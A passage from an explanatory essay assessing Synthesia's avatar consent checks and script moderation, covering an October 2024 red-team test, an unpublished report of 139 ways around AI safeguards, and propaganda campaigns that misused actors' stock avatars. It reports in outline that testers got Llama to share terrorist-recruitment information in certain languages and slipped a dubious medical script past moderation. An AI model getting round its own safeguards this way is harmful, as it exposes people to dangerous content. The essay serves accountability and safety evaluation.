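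The formula also assumes that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, which they almost certainly weren't. Some testers worked together, and some methods were presumably much better than others. Testers would learn less from 40 variations on a weak method than from 40 different methods. A real attacker could also keep using one successful method until Synthesia noticed, so an average over many methods could understate the danger.

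Synthesia had months to prepare, and it had staff at the event. Kennedy and colleagues note the criticism that companies' in-house tests are often not sufficiently "blinded", meaning that the people being tested know too much about the test. Outside testers solve part of this problem. But moderators could have recognised the dedicated accounts, and Synthesia doesn't say whether the moderators knew which accounts belonged to testers.

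The test is also old. It took place about a year before Synthesia let users make an avatar from a single photo, so it did not cover the method Synthesia now recommends. Software for faking a live face has had two more years to improve.

### The report that never appeared

The organisers' findings might have answered some of these questions. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, the testers found a total of 139 new ways around the safeguards of four systems: Synthesia's avatar generator, Meta's Llama language model, a modeling platform from the company Anote, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco.

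The Decoder gives no separate count for Synthesia. The only product it names in an example is Llama, which would share information about joining terrorist groups if asked in certain languages. It also mentions unnamed systems that disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. None of these examples involves an unauthorised avatar. The figure of 139 therefore shouldn't be treated as a count of Synthesia's failures, and it neither contradicts nor confirms the company's account.

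People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. Nothing in this explanation suggests that Synthesia's results were the reason. Kennedy and colleagues later described how the event worked but did not publish results for each company. They called the organisers' government partner "undisclosed", although Synthesia had already named it as NIST.

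### Case studies, certificates and expert opinion

Synthesia's other credentials are weaker evidence of whether an impostor could get through. The Partnership on AI published a case study on the company's use of consent and moderation, but it labels the study as Synthesia's own submission and doesn't audit the companies that support its framework. The study describes what Synthesia intended and which cases it found difficult, but it isn't an independent finding that the safeguards work.

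The ISO 42001 certificate involves an outside assessment, and a company with a certified management system is more likely to notice and fix failures in its face matching. But the certificate doesn't limit or measure how many impostors the matching lets through, so two certified companies could have very different error rates.

Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, whose framework Synthesia helped launch, welcomed the company's efforts but cautioned that the process is never flawless. Her judgement seems fair, though general.

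Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, was more enthusiastic, praising the company's "robust content moderation" in Voica's *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (2025). Someone made a deepfake of her during her 2022 election campaign, so she knows better than most people what the consent rule is meant to prevent. But she now advises the company on its AI Futures Council, whose members Synthesia chose. Neither she nor Leibowicz offered a measure of how well the checks work.

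### Consent to a face and consent to a script

Even with a perfect identity check, a serious objection would remain, because a person who agrees to become an avatar has not agreed to everything customers will make it say.

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor, signed a contract with Synthesia in 2021. According to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?*, he worried about the scope of the agreement and contacted his agent, union and lawyers. Synthesia assured him that customers would not use his avatar for illegal or unsavoury purposes. Two years later, someone sent him a video in which his avatar, posing as a news anchor, claimed that Venezuela was thriving and that the media had exaggerated its financial troubles.

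The consent check could not have helped him, because he was the person in the footage and he had agreed. He had also taken more advice before signing than most people would.

An actor in an ordinary advertisement can read the script before performing it, but the actor behind a stock avatar can rely only on Synthesia's content rules. He can still give real consent, just as people who pose for stock photographs agree to a range of uses without seeing each one. But that consent depends on Synthesia keeping customers within the agreed range. If Synthesia fails to block a propaganda script, the actor appears in something he didn't agree to, even though he signed a valid consent form.

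Dewhirst's case was part of a wider campaign. El País' *They're not TV anchors, they're avatars* (2023) identified two Synthesia stock avatars, "Noah" and "Daren", as presenters on a supposed news channel called House of News. Noah argued that Venezuela's economy was healthier than people claimed, while Daren talked about the profits from a baseball tournament. The videos also ran as paid advertisements on TikTok and aired on the state broadcaster. Vice reported that one had 270,000 views on YouTube and that it was unclear whether the Maduro government had helped to make the videos. YouTube suspended five accounts that had shared such material, including House of News (The Irish Times, 2023), but the videos had already reached a large audience.

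An earlier warning came in late 2022, when Graphika found a pro-China influence operation promoting two videos from an invented outlet called Wolf News. Neither video passed 300 views. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* reports that the researchers at first took the presenters for hired actors. A reverse image search turned up the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, and in one of these the male presenter introduced himself as an avatar. Graphika found both presenters in Synthesia's catalogue, under the names "Anna" and "Jason", although Synthesia's website stated at the time that it did not tolerate political content and that all content would go through "an explicit internal screening process".

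In January 2023, videos appeared in support of the military junta in Burkina Faso. The AI Incident Database (2025), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that Synthesia confirmed the videos broke its terms and banned the user. Anna also appeared in the videos, according to a New York Times report reproduced there, so one real actor's face was used to promote two governments within a few months.

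AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms... and regretted it* (2025) reports that Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for €4,600 and later discovered that someone had used his image to promote Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's leader. Any Synthesia customer could use his likeness.

### Synthesia's response

Synthesia's chief executive, Riparbelli, told The New York Times in 2023 that he took "full responsibility for anything that happens on our platform" and called for clearer rules from policymakers. Synthesia later told Deadline that moderation was "an ever-evolving challenge" and that it had strengthened its protections.

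Voica was more specific with AFP, saying that a few videos had got through partly because of a gap in how Synthesia enforced its rules on propaganda, exaggerated claims, and content that was accurate but polarising. This fits some of the examples, such as a Wolf News video that stressed the importance of cooperation between China and the United States for the world economy. A moderator looking for false statements might have let it pass. The gap explains less well why political content in general got through, since the company had already banned it. But moderators may have seen less than viewers did, because a customer can add a fake news channel's logo after exporting a video.

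Synthesia tightened its content rules after these cases, and the second half of the October 2024 test gives some idea of whether its moderation had improved. Testers wrote more than 75 scripts on six prohibited subjects, including political content, hate, fraud and medical advice, and tried them with both stock and personal avatars. Synthesia reported that it blocked all but one. For one success in 75 attempts, the same calculation as before gives an upper limit of about 6% on the share of prohibited scripts that get through. The evidence is weaker for political content alone. If the testers divided their scripts evenly, only about a dozen were political, and a dozen failed attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 22%.

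The script that got through was a short, authoritative-sounding text, written with ChatGPT, about diagnosing cancer from how human cells respond to sunlight. Like the earlier propaganda, it sounded reasonable. Blatant threats and scams are probably easier to catch than a calm presenter making a dubious claim.

In March 2025, Synthesia also announced a programme for the actors. According to Voica, selected actors, who had previously received only a flat fee, would advise the company and receive options from a pool of shares worth $1 million. The options vest monthly over up to four years. Synthesia chooses actors whose avatars are popular with customers or have featured in its marketing.

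According to the announcement, any actor may also opt out at any time, after which Synthesia deletes the avatar. This right is valuable, and some other companies offer worse terms. Adam Coy, an actor in New York, told AFP that he sold another company, MCM, the use of his avatar for a year for $1,000. The avatar later appeared in videos claiming to come from the future and predicting disasters. His contract allowed this because it ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer who spoke to AFP about such contracts in general, said that her clients hadn't fully understood what they were agreeing to. She warned against perpetual and irrevocable terms, which Synthesia avoids by offering a fixed term and an opt-out.

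The programme does less for an actor in Dewhirst's position. Opting out prevents new videos but doesn't remove a propaganda clip already exported and posted. Advising the company on its policies doesn't give an actor a veto over scripts. The company awards shares based on an avatar's popularity, and the announcement offers no compensation for misuse, so an actor whose avatar customers rarely choose could appear in a propaganda video and receive nothing beyond the original fee.
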